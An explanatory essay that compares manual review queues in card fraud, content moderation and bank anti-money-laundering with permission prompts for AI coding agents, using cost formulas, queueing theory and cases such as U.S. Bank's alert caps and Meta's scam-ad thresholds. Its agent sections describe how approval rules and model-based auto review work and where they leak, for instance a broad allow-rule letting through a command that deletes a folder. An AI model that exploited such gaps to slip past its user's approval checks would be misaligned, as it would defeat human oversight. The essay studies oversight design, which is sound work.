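# What manual review queues in fraud and moderation predict about human approval of agent actions

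## How review queues work in card fraud, content moderation and AI agents

A manual review queue is a list of items that software has set aside for a person to approve or refuse. Online shops use review queues to stop orders placed with stolen cards, and social media companies use them to find posts that break their rules. In both cases, software decides most items and people review the rest.

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and send requests over the internet as well as write text. Many agents have a similar review step. Before a risky action, the agent asks its user for permission, and the user reads a line or two and answers yes or no. People have only recently started measuring whether users catch the bad requests, while fraud and moderation teams have tracked what their reviewers approve, refuse and miss for much longer. If the two kinds of review are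 similar enough, the fraud and moderation records should help predict how well users will review agent actions.

### A card order

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large online merchant that used a model to score card orders for risk, from 0 to 1,000, before they went through. The merchant automatically approved every order under 500, which was 82.1% of the total, and automatically refused every order above 617, another 3.2%. Fraud analysts reviewed the orders in between, a range called the review band. The scores at which the treatment of an order changes, here 500 and 617, are called thresholds.

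Rules can also send cases to the queue. The same merchant had its own rules that sent analysts some orders with scores outside the band. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com (2021), describes departments where investigators write such rules themselves. An investigator who finds a new kind of fraud adds a rule to catch similar cases.

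The analyst who opens the laptop order sees the billing and shipping addresses, the location and type of the buyer's device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the order, refuse it, or pass it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. In an experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, three professional analysts averaged between 51 and 79 seconds an order, depending on what the screen showed them. Those averages include ten minutes for each order passed to a senior colleague. Approving a fraudulent order costs the merchant the goods and a surcharge from the card processors, while refusing a genuine one may lose the sale and sometimes the customer.

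A cardholder who finds a payment they never made may complain to their bank weeks after the order, and the bank can reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. Under Visa's 2024 guide for merchants, the bank sends the dispute to the merchant's card processor, which forwards it to the merchant, who either pays or contests it with evidence. A merchant that cannot remedy the dispute takes the loss. The main exception is when the merchant used Visa's authentication service to check the buyer's identity, which protects it from certain fraud disputes. Across all types of debit-card payment, merchants absorbed 49.9% of fraud losses in 2023 and card issuers absorbed 28.3%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. These figures cover only issuers subject to that rule.

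A merchant often learns whether an order it approved was fraudulent, but slowly. Cardholders generally have up to 120 days to dispute a payment, and up to 540 in some cases, according to the payment company Adyen. Disputes are also an imperfect sign that an approval was wrong. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), a survey of merchants, respondents attributed 17% of fraudulent disputes to customers who had received what they bought and then abused the dispute process. The merchant learns much less about orders it refused, since a payment that never happened cannot produce a chargeback. Tax and colleagues make this point about automatic blocks, which hide the evidence that would show whether the block was right.

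### Counting what happens: 1,000 invented orders

A few rates describe any queue like this one. The numbers below are made up but close to what a real company might see. "Bad" means fraudulent.

| What happened to the order | Orders | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved automatically | 810 | 9 | 801 |
| Reviewed and approved | 120 | 12 | 108 |
| Reviewed and refused | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Refused automatically | 40 | 36 | 4 |
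| Total | 1,000 | 75 | 925 |

The escalation rate is the share of all items that go to a person, here 150 of 1,000, or 15%. The other rates cover only those 150 items. Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that are bad, 30 of 150, or 20%. The approval rate is the share of reviewed items that the reviewer lets through, 120 of 150, or 80%. The catch rate, or recall, is the share of bad items under review that the reviewer refuses, 18 of 30, or 60%. The false refusal rate is the share of good items under review that the reviewer refuses, 12 of 120, or 10%.

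The catch rate in the table leaves out the nine bad orders that no person saw. Of the 21 bad orders that got through, the reviewer approved 12 and the other nine did not meet the threshold for review, so this shop would still have fraud even with a perfect reviewer. A real shop can fill in only the table's first column on the day. It can calculate its escalation rate and approval rate immediately because they require only a count of decisions. Prevalence, catch rate and false refusal rate depend on knowing which orders were bad, so the shop must wait for chargebacks or pay for some other check.

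The merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied had roughly 15% of its orders in the review band, and 15% of the reviewed orders were fraudulent. (Their paper uses "escalate" to mean passing an order up to a senior analyst, which is separate from the escalation rate.) Visa puts manual screening at 21% in 2026, down from 25% in 2024, though the survey is inconsistent about whether these are shares of orders or of merchants. Merchants declined 18% of the orders they screened by hand, which implies an approval rate of about 82%.

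### A flagged post

In *QUEST* (2021), Makhijani, Shah and colleagues describe the moderation queue at Facebook, where they worked. A review task begins when a user reports a post or a classifier, a model trained to spot violations, flags it. Two users who report the same post create two tasks. Software sorts the tasks by attributes such as language, region and suspected offence. A reviewer with the right skills then compares the post with the company's written standards and clears it, hands it to another reviewer, or acts against it, for instance by removing it. A review can take a few seconds or many minutes. Some judgements are hard. For example, whether a comment is bullying can depend on who is speaking to whom.

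Unlike the laptop order, a post can do harm while it waits for review, because the damage depends on how many people see it. Facebook therefore also built models to predict a post's future views, which can help put the most urgent posts first.

The platform has only partial control over what arrives for review. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, explains that a platform can change how many posts its classifiers send to review by raising or lowering their threshold. User reports have no such threshold, so the platform can influence them only indirectly, for example by asking for more detail on the reporting form, which puts some people off.

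Moderators also use a different measure, usually the action rate, which is the share of closed cases in which the platform acted on the post. This is roughly one minus the approval rate, except that closed cases can include automated decisions. "Prevalence" in moderation normally means the rate of violations across the whole platform, which is far lower than the rate in a queue of suspicious items. Facebook reported that hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of content views in the third quarter of 2020.

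When a platform removes a post, the user who wrote it may appeal, and another reviewer looks again. Some platforms also let the person who reported a post appeal a decision to leave it up. Separately, quality teams re-check past decisions to estimate an error rate. All of these checks compare a decision with a second opinion on the same written policy, whereas a chargeback is a loss reported by somebody outside the company. TSPA warns that even the share of decisions overturned on appeal is hard to interpret, since a low figure can mean that reviewers were right or that users have given up appealing.

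### A command from a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent wants to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code checks the command against deny rules, which block an action, then ask rules, which prompt the user for approval, and then allow rules, which let the action run without a prompt. The first matching rule applies, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. Claude Code also has a built-in set of read-only commands, such as those for listing files or searching text, which it ordinarily runs without asking.

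In what Anthropic calls Manual mode, most other commands bring up a permission prompt. The prompt for the tests shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a few choices. The user can answer yes, no, or yes without being asked again. The last choice saves a rule that allows `npm test`, with any options after it, in all later sessions in that project. Approvals of file edits lapse when the session ends. A bare "no" stops the agent's turn, but if the user adds a comment, the agent receives it as a reason and carries on working.

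An allow-rule permits commands by matching their text. `git log *` permits a harmless family of commands that show a project's history, while `git *` permits everything the version-control program git can do, including overwriting work. If the agent chains several commands together, each one has to pass. But when a rule permits a program that launches other programs, the matching doesn't restrict what gets launched. A rule that permits `devbox run *` also permits `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the contents of the current folder.

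In manual mode, therefore, no risk score determines which actions go to review. The reviewer sees whatever actions the rules leave undecided and can change those rules with a single keypress, often in the middle of a task. Fraud investigators also write rules, but theirs catch more fraud, while a developer's allow-rule permanently removes a whole class of actions from the queue.

OpenAI instead bases review more on how far a command can reach than on its wording. Its coding agent, Codex, runs inside a sandbox, an enclosure enforced by the operating system that typically confines the agent to the current project folder, with network access off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an accompanying approval policy that sets when the agent must stop and ask. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a command that can run within the sandbox goes ahead without review.

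Claude Code now defaults to auto mode, in which, according to Anthropic, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for new sessions on most subscription plans from August 14, citing among other things a 97% approval rate under manual review. Auto mode has since become the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code on every plan, although organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode.

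Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The first tier, which runs freely, covers tools that cannot change anything and actions that the user's own rules permit. The second covers edits inside the project folder, which also run freely because the developer can inspect and undo them later through version control. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewing model. Auto mode disables the broadest allow-rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip that model. A person is brought in when an ask rule applies, or when the model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is closer to card fraud review than Manual mode was, because software decides nearly every case and a person handles the few that remain.

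### The three systems side by side

| | Card fraud | Content moderation | Coding agent, Manual mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Professional fraud analysts | Trained reviewers, thousands of them at the largest platforms | The user who set the task |
| Who bears the loss from a bad approval | Usually the merchant, sometimes the card issuer | People who see the post, and the platform's reputation | The user, their employer, and anyone who shares the affected systems |
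| How fast a decision is needed | Before the goods ship | Within a target time, with harm growing as views mount | At once, because the agent has stopped to wait |
| Whether the truth emerges | Often for approved orders, through chargebacks; rarely for refused ones | As a second opinion, on appeal or re-check | Only if somebody notices the damage |

Unlike the others, the reviewer in the right-hand column has a stake in getting the task finished, works alone, and has nobody to report back months later on whether the decision was right. How much these differences weaken the comparison is best judged after seeing the evidence.

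Anti-money-laundering teams at banks are another source of evidence. Their software flags suspicious payments, and analysts either clear each alert or pass it on for a possible report to the authorities. These teams are useful to study because regulators have published figures from inside banks, while shops and platforms guard their operating numbers. For example, Amarasinghe and colleagues withheld the merchant's name, and Makhijani and colleagues obscured the scales on their charts to protect company data.

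A queue also has parts that can be examined separately: where the threshold sits, how many items the reviewers can handle, how well they judge, what share they approve, how adversaries respond, and how the operator discovers its own mistakes. For each part, the record from fraud, moderation and banking supports a testable prediction about agents. For example, if reviewers who seldom see bad items miss a larger share of them, then developers who see one dangerous command in a thousand prompts should miss many of those commands. Measurements of how people answer permission prompts can confirm or refute this. Such a prediction could well fail, since a developer approving a command in their own project may know far more about it than a fraud analyst knows about a stranger's laptop.

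## Setting the threshold for human review, and how cost moves it

The merchant that sent orders scoring between 500 and 617 to its analysts had to choose those two limits. Reviews cost money and analysts make mistakes, so a review is worth paying for only when the software's own decision would be risky enough. A short calculation gives the range of risk where that is true. Companies don't always set their thresholds this way. In the cases where internal records have become public, the thresholds depended largely on the number of reviewers and the revenue at stake.

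### When a review is worth paying for

Take an item that is bad with probability p. Approving a bad item loses L, and refusing a good one loses M. A review costs c. The reviewer has a catch rate r and a false refusal rate f. The average cost of each way of handling the item is then:

- Approve automatically: pL
- Refuse automatically: (1 − p)M
- Send to a reviewer: c + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)fM

The review line adds up the cost of the review, the bad items the reviewer lets through and the good items the reviewer refuses.

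Suppose a fraudulent order costs a shop $100, a wrongly refused order costs $20 and a review costs $3. The analyst who reviews orders catches 60% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly refuses 10% of the good ones.

| Chance the order is bad | Approve | Refuse | Review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.00 | $19.60 | $5.76 | Approve |
| 15% | $15.00 | $17.00 | $10.70 | Review |
| 40% | $40.00 | $12.00 | $20.20 | Refuse |

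The edges of the review band are the points where review costs exactly as much as one of the automatic choices. Solving for p gives:

- Review beats approval when p is above (c + fM) / (rL + fM)
- Review beats refusal when p is below ((1 − f)M − c) / ((1 − f)M + (1 − r)L)

For this shop the lower edge is 5/62, or about 8%, and the upper edge is 15/58, or about 26%.

The band depends heavily on the catch rate. If the analyst catches only 30% of the fraud, the edges move to 5/32 and 15/88, or about 16% and 17%. An order with a 15% chance of fraud now costs $15.20 to review and $15 to approve, so the shop does slightly better by approving it without review. If the catch rate is below 28%, the band disappears and the shop should let software decide every order. With a perfect analyst, the band would run from 3% to 85%, so a shop that wrongly believes its analysts are perfect will send them far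 too many orders.

In general, a band exists only if c is less than (r − f) × LM / (L + M). Here r − f measures how much more often the reviewer refuses bad items than good ones. If the reviewer refuses both equally often, r − f is zero and review adds nothing, even if it is free.

Order size matters too. If fraud costs $10 and a wrong refusal costs $2, a tenth of the earlier losses, the $3 review is never worth buying. If they cost $1,000 and $200, the band runs from about 4% to 31%. Using one pair of thresholds for all orders will therefore waste analysts' time on cheap orders and miss expensive ones worth reviewing.

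*Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud*, by Nanduri, Jia and colleagues, describes software that Microsoft built to make this kind of calculation for its online sales. The software picks the decision with the best long-term profit, allowing for what the card-issuing bank and the manual reviewers will do next. Between 2016 and 2018, Microsoft saved $75 million in fraud losses and rejected fewer good orders. It also improved its risk models over the same period, so not all of these gains came from the decision rule.

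The calculation works only if p is a real probability, and a risk score of 500 out of 1,000 does not mean a 50% chance of fraud. To turn scores into probabilities, someone has to check what share of orders at each score turned out to be fraudulent, which is hard for orders the shop refused.

It also doesn't specify whose losses count. A card merchant usually pays for the fraud it approves. A bank that overlooks money laundering may lose nothing unless a regulator fines it, and a platform that runs a scam advertisement gets paid for it. If a company counts only its own losses, L can be very small, and hardly anything seems worth reviewing.

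### When headcount sets the threshold

The calculation assumes that a company can buy as many reviews as it likes at the same price, but a team of fixed size can do only so many a month. The simplest approach for such a team is to rank items by risk and review as many of the riskiest as it can handle. The threshold is then the score of the last item reviewed, and it moves whenever the volume of items changes.

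Suppose a queue has no automatic refusal, so every item is either reviewed or let through. Each month 1,000 items have at least an 8% chance of being bad, 500 have at least a 15% chance and 250 have at least a 25% chance. With the shop's costs and its better analyst, all 1,000 are worth reviewing. If the team can review only 500 a month, the threshold is 15%. If business then doubles while the team stays the same size, 500 items a month will have at least a 25% chance of being bad, so the threshold rises to 25%.

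At that point, one more review would cost $3 and prevent an average of $13.50 in losses. The company is acting as if a review cost $13.50, although nobody there chose that price.

Ranking items makes sense when reviewers are scarce, and no company can hire a trained team overnight. It becomes a problem when the cap on reviews stays in place for years and nobody checks the items below it. A company can check by testing items just below the threshold. If the threshold is right, about 8% of them should be bad, which is the break-even rate in this example. A much higher rate means the company is skipping reviews that would save more than they cost.

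### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank ran this test for about five years, disliked the results and stopped. The main account is the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces money-laundering rules. The *Complaint* (2018) from the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York adds detail and sets out the government's allegations in the related lawsuit.

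The bank's software scored customers' activity every month and also ran 22 rules, called queries, to detect suspicious patterns. Either a score or a query could raise an alert, and an investigator then decided whether to file a suspicious activity report with the government. US banks must file one when they have reason to suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more involve illegal funds, are designed to evade the reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose.

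On the software vendor's advice, the bank set the scoring tool to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of flagging everything above a given level of risk. According to the complaint, the bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts.

The caps matched the size of the staff. The bank had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and still only about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee wrote in notes that the number of query alerts worked was based "solely on staffing levels" and called this a risk. In 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The bank also lost some investigators because it paid them less than its competitors did.

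From 2007 the bank had investigators review samples of activity just below the query caps. In November 2011 staff reviewed the past year's tests. FinCEN puts the share that led to a suspicious activity report at 50% on average, while the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York gives a range of 30% to 80%. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but in April 2012 the bank ended the testing instead. FinCEN concluded that the bank did this because the tests kept exposing a problem it was not fixing.

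The 50% figure comes from samples taken immediately below the caps, where one would expect the most bad items, so it doesn't mean that half of everything the bank ignored was suspicious. In 2014 a consultant sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the query caps and found 26 (38%) with activity that had no reasonable explanation. For the scoring tool, the figure was 21 of 97 accounts (22%).

A later, much larger review found an even lower rate. Under an order from its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank re-examined several six-month periods without the caps and with some other gaps closed. The review produced 24,179 extra alerts and 2,121 late reports, or roughly one report for every eleven alerts. Even at that lower rate, the reports covered about $719 million of transactions.

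The bank also kept activity from its investigators by barring queries from flagging an account again for 90 days after a query alert, however suspicious its activity looked and even if the earlier alert had led to a report. FinCEN cites a 2013 review of just three queries, which found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. An agent's "don't ask again" option also lets one decision exempt later activity from review, though the user must have approved something first.

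The OCC had warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff, and bank officials had avoided telling the regulator about the caps. The bank began to fix its monitoring in June 2014, after questions from the OCC led the bank's chief risk officer to bring in outside lawyers. Missed laundering had cost the bank little for years before regulators made it expensive, with FinCEN eventually setting the penalty at $185 million.

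### Meta's thresholds for scam advertisers

Meta's handling of scam ads shows the same pressure on the threshold for automatic refusal. In late 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents, working with Engen Tham on one of the articles. The Pulitzer Prizes published the articles in full as part of a prize-winning entry.

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain it was committing fraud. Below that threshold, where a card merchant might have sent the case to an analyst, Meta charged likely scammers more to win its ad auctions, a practice it called "penalty bids".

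With no reviewer involved, refusal has a lower expected loss than approval when p is above M / (L + M). For that to equal 95%, M must be 19 times L, so the threshold makes sense only if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a fraudulent one continue. Penalty bids should prevent some of the harm, so the ratio applies to the harm that remains. Meta may never have thought about it in these terms, but a company that gave more weight to its users' losses would have started banning advertisers well below 95%.

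Meta also limited enforcement directly by revenue. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million for the first half of the year. The manager in charge noted that revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers counted toward this limit, along with revenue lost by blocking scams. The limit was in effect a budget for refusing advertisers, unlike U.S. Bank's budget for reviews. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

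Meta gave bigger spenders more leeway. It would block a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. When software flagged advertisements bought through Meta's main Chinese agencies, they stayed up until a person had reviewed them, which could take days or never happen if staff were busy. Horwitz tested this with an advertisement promising a 10% weekly return. Meta's systems quickly shut it down in an early test without an agency, but more than 20,000 people saw it when Horwitz bought it through agency accounts.

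In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. That figure covers messages, not advertisements. It also combines reports that nobody dealt with and reports that Meta judged wrongly, so it doesn't show how often reviewers caught fraud. The staff's goal was to dismiss no more than 75% of valid reports in future.

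Stone said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. He also said that tests of penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, which suggests that the policy was more than a way to earn money from scammers. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questioned how reassuring the fall in reports was, given that Meta's own staff had found it was failing to act on so many valid ones. Users who get no response may stop reporting.

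Meta's record in China suggests enforcement could have been tighter. Ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content brought in about 19% of Meta's revenue from Chinese advertisers in 2024. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

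In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, who used to run business integrity at Meta, says a platform can measure how often each agency's advertisements break the rules and drop the worst agencies. This would need far fewer decisions than judging advertisements one at a time. But when Meta's staff discussed punishing the large Chinese agencies behind many of the banned advertisements, one employee said that "the revenue impact is too high".

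Taiwan raised the price of a bad approval by telling Meta to verify the identity of all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profits in Taiwan. Taiwan's digital ministry says that advertisements for investment scams fell by 96%, though it had also introduced other measures, including its own AI scanner. Meta's own tests in places with mandatory verification found an immediate drop of up to 29%.

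Meta expected that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue, and decided against it. Stone called verification "not a silver bullet" and said that advertisers Meta considers verified now bring in 70% of its revenue. Some of the advertisements blocked in Taiwan reappeared in other countries, so the Taiwanese threshold mainly helped people in Taiwan.

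### Merchants under cost pressure

Merchants have a stronger reason than Meta to catch fraud because they usually bear the losses, but they too are focusing more on cost. In Visa's survey, the share of fraud professionals who named minimising operating costs as their top priority rose from 10% in 2024 to 29% in 2026. For the first time in the survey's history, minimising costs ranked level with reducing fraud and improving the customer's experience. Of those surveyed, 52% expected spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years.

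Some of the rise may come from a change in respondents, since the 2026 survey included more merchants from Europe and Latin America and fewer from North America and Asia. Among members of the Merchant Risk Council, a trade body whose members tend to be large and report better fraud results, only 13% put cost first.

The survey also didn't include a question about where merchants set their thresholds. They are screening a smaller share of orders by hand, but that could be a sensible response to better software or less fraud. The results on fraud are mixed. Merchants reported fewer kinds of attack than a year earlier, but the fraudulent share of orders rose from 3.0% to 3.5%. The survey is good evidence that budgets are under pressure, but only weak evidence that this pressure has moved thresholds.

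### AI in place of moderators

Platforms can also cut the cost of review by replacing human reviewers with models. According to TechRound, Meta's integrity report for early 2025 described language models that took posts out of the moderation queue when their confidence that the posts were harmless was high enough. Around the same time, Meta wrote that these models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", as quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

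Meta (2026) then announced in March that it would roll out more advanced AI enforcement across its apps over the next few years to find scams and other serious violations more accurately. It promised to deploy the systems only once they "consistently perform better than our current methods" (quoted in Social Media Today), and to rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) noted that those contractors have included Accenture.

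By mid-2026, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people at Meta, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year and expected to save billions of dollars a year.

Meta disputes that cost is the reason for the switch and points to quality. In its tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more real violations. If those results hold, the case for the switch is strong, because a reviewer that is both cheaper and more accurate is better in every respect in the review-band calculation. Cutting the price of a review from $3 to 3 cents, with accuracy unchanged, would widen the example band from 8–26% to about 3–31%. Meta could therefore use some of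 its savings to check posts that were not worth paying a person to review.

But some employees told the Guardian that the remaining moderators work in "skeleton teams" and that the AI handles nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints, which include wrongly removed posts and mistakes that are now harder to get fixed. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a passage of the Guardian article reporting that some teams had lost half or even two-thirds of their staff.

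Both accounts could be true. Meta's figures are averages, and a system can do better on average while doing worse in a language with relatively few posts. It would then make sense to keep people for the languages and offences where they still have a higher catch rate, and use the models elsewhere. Cutting moderators across the board would save more money but lose that advantage.

Meta trained its models partly on decisions that people had made in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. With fewer people deciding cases, Meta will have fewer new examples for training and testing the models, which gives it another reason to keep some human judgement.

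Apart from money and accuracy, a good argument for switching to AI is that moderators spend their days looking at some of the worst material people post, and it traumatises some of them. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur on the resulting bind, in which people object both when moderators suffer and when AI takes their jobs.

### What this predicts for agent approvals

A permission prompt interrupts the user and takes a few seconds of their attention. Suppose that costs 25 cents, or 15 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour. If one action in 1,000 is bad, the user catches 60% of the bad ones and false refusals cost nothing, then a prompt pays for itself only when a bad action would do more than about $417 of damage. If the user catches only 30%, that threshold doubles to about $833. If one action in 100,000 is bad, the threshold is about $41,700 even when the user catches 60%.

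So it makes sense to stop prompting for most actions, such as running a project's tests, which rarely does much harm. But deleting a production database could easily justify a prompt even if it almost never goes wrong. A user who followed the calculation would keep prompts where the likely damage is large, however annoying they became.

The record from banks and platforms suggests that many users won't do this. The prediction is that people will loosen approval rules until the remaining prompts fit the attention they have, with little regard for the risk of what they stop seeing. Three things should follow:

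- As agents do more work per hour, the number of prompts each person answers should stay roughly level, while the share of actions that reach a person falls.
- Users should remove the prompts that appear most often, including some for actions that could do serious damage.
- If someone samples the actions that have just stopped needing approval, bad ones should turn up about as often as they do among the actions people still review.

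The last of these applies U.S. Bank's below-threshold test to an agent. If bad actions in the sample were rare and could do little damage, that would count against the prediction. So would evidence that users keep prompts for destructive commands after allowing everything else, or that they tighten their rules when they move to a project with more at stake.

The prediction may well be too pessimistic. U.S. Bank and Meta saved money by reviewing or refusing less, while other people bore much of the harm. Developers often have to fix the damage their own agents do, so they have more reason to choose a threshold carefully. But prompts interrupt them dozens of times a day, and they may never have seen an agent do serious damage, so they could easily underestimate L until something goes wrong.

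## Review speed, backlogs and what happens under overload

The calculations so far have assumed that every review has a fixed cost. In a working queue, each review also delays the items behind it, and this delay grows steeply once reviewers have little time to spare. When items arrive faster than people can judge them, a company can let the queue grow, hurry its reviewers or let software decide. Coinbase, YouTube and Facebook have between them done all three, and their figures give some idea of the damage.

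### How fast reviewers work

The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) describes a study in which doctoral student Tania Chatterjee interviewed content moderators in India. They usually had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 19 seconds each if they took no breaks. In that time they had to make sense of posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East.

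The pace of work affected moderators' decisions. Chatterjee watched moderators work over a shared screen and saw them pick the quick cases and leave the complicated ones. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, and moderators were more likely to remove the post. They also relied on tools that remove flagged words, because that was quicker than forming their own view.

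*Hard Questions*, a 2018 Facebook post by Silver, describes a gentler system. It calls the idea that quotas drive reviewers a misconception, and says Facebook did not require them to judge a set number of posts and used estimates of how long each type of review takes only to plan staffing. This may have been true of Facebook in 2018 but not of the platforms in Chatterjee's study. A staffing estimate can also become a quota in practice if an outsourcing firm has to clear a given volume with a given number of people. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) draws on earlier research to put a typical moderator's load at hundreds of items a day, so 1,500 is probably at the fast end.

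Fraud analysts appear to take longer. The three in the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues averaged 51 to 79 seconds an order. At that pace, an analyst could review at most 365 to 565 orders in eight hours without a break. Fraud teams seldom publish how many cases each analyst handles, so outsiders cannot tell how close actual workloads come to that limit.

Even fast reviewers can see only a small fraction of what people post. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If each reviewer judged 1,500 posts a day for 22 days a month, together they would cover less than 1% of the posts.

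### Why waiting times jump

A reviewer who takes 20 seconds an item can finish 0.05 items a second, which is the service rate. The arrival rate is the average number of new items a second. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from an item's arrival to its decision is 1 divided by (service rate − arrival rate). The load is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, which is the share of time the reviewer is busy.

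| Load | Average time to a decision | Average number of items waiting or under review | Time to work off 100 extra items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 seconds | 9 | 5.6 hours |
| 95% | 400 seconds | 19 | 11 hours |
| 99% | 2,000 seconds | 99 | 56 hours |

At 90% load, the average item takes 200 seconds, with 20 spent under review and 180 waiting. Raising the load to 99% adds only a tenth more work but makes the average item take ten times as long.

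Items arrive in bursts, and a reviewer, who can't save up quiet minutes for later, can clear the backlog from a burst only in spare time. At 99% load, the reviewer has 36 spare seconds an hour, which isn't enough for two items. Above 100%, the average wait never stabilizes because the backlog keeps growing. If arrivals exceed capacity by 10%, this reviewer falls behind by 18 more items every hour.

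The formula rests on strong assumptions. One reviewer takes items in order of arrival and works at the same pace however long the line gets. Items arrive at random around a steady average rate, and none leaves before its review. Review times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If every review took exactly 20 seconds, the average wait at 90% load would halve, from 180 seconds to 90.

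The number of reviewers matters even more. At 90% load, ten people sharing one queue would decide on an item an average of 33 seconds after it arrives, compared with 200 seconds for one person, because all ten are rarely stuck on slow items at once. Large moderation teams can therefore run close to full load without long waits, but a developer approving an agent's commands works alone and cannot.

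### What Facebook's simulation adds

Facebook's review queues break most of these assumptions. Makhijani and colleagues point out that the numbers of posts and reviewers both change through the day, and that there are too few reviewers for textbook results to hold. The harm from a delay is also hard to quantify, because nobody knows how bad a post is until a reviewer looks at it. The team therefore built QUEST, a simulator that replays past review tasks and reviewers' schedules to estimate a change's effects. Testing changes on the live system is risky because they are slow to reverse, and ordinary experiments don't work well when the same reviewers serve several queues.

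In one example, the simulator tested moving a queue from reviewers in India and the Philippines to reviewers in Texas. Before the move, there were 1,601 hours of work for 1,660 hours of reviewer time, a load of 96.4%, and an average item took 189 seconds from arrival to decision. The move raised the work to 1,653 hours, the load to 99.6%, and the average time to 1,343 seconds.

So about 3% more work made decisions take seven times as long. The simple formula predicts that they would take about eight times as long, since spare time fell from 59 hours to seven. This is only one example, but it suggests that delays in real review systems jump suddenly, as the formula predicts.

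Makhijani and colleagues also found it hard to measure the available reviewing time, because working hours include stretches of inactivity that they had to estimate from gaps in mouse and keyboard use. A team that looks 90% busy on its schedule may therefore have much less than 10% of its reviewing time free.

When reviewers can't reach everything, the order they work in determines what they miss. One formula in QUEST ranked cases by their chance of becoming urgent, plus an amount that grew with time in the queue. Giving waiting time more weight reduced missed deadlines but slowed the handling of urgent cases. Another test compared working through queues in strict order of importance with giving each group of queues a share of reviewers' time. Strict order did better when reviewers were scarce, though it can leave the least important queue without reviewers.

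### Sending fewer items when the queue is long

A company can also respond to a long review queue by sending fewer items to it. In a rule worked out by Lykouris and Weng, software estimates the harm of deciding a new post without a human reviewer, over the whole time the post is likely to attract views. It also estimates how much the post would delay others in the queue, based on how many similar posts are already waiting. It sends the post to review only if the harm, suitably weighted, is greater than the delay. The threshold for review therefore rises and falls with the length of the queue.

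In the card shop example from the previous section, each review cost $3 and the review band ran from an 8% to a 26% chance of fraud. If delays on a busy afternoon add $3 to the cost of each review, the band narrows to between 13% and 21%. If they add $6, the band disappears, and the shop should let software decide every order until the queue gets shorter.

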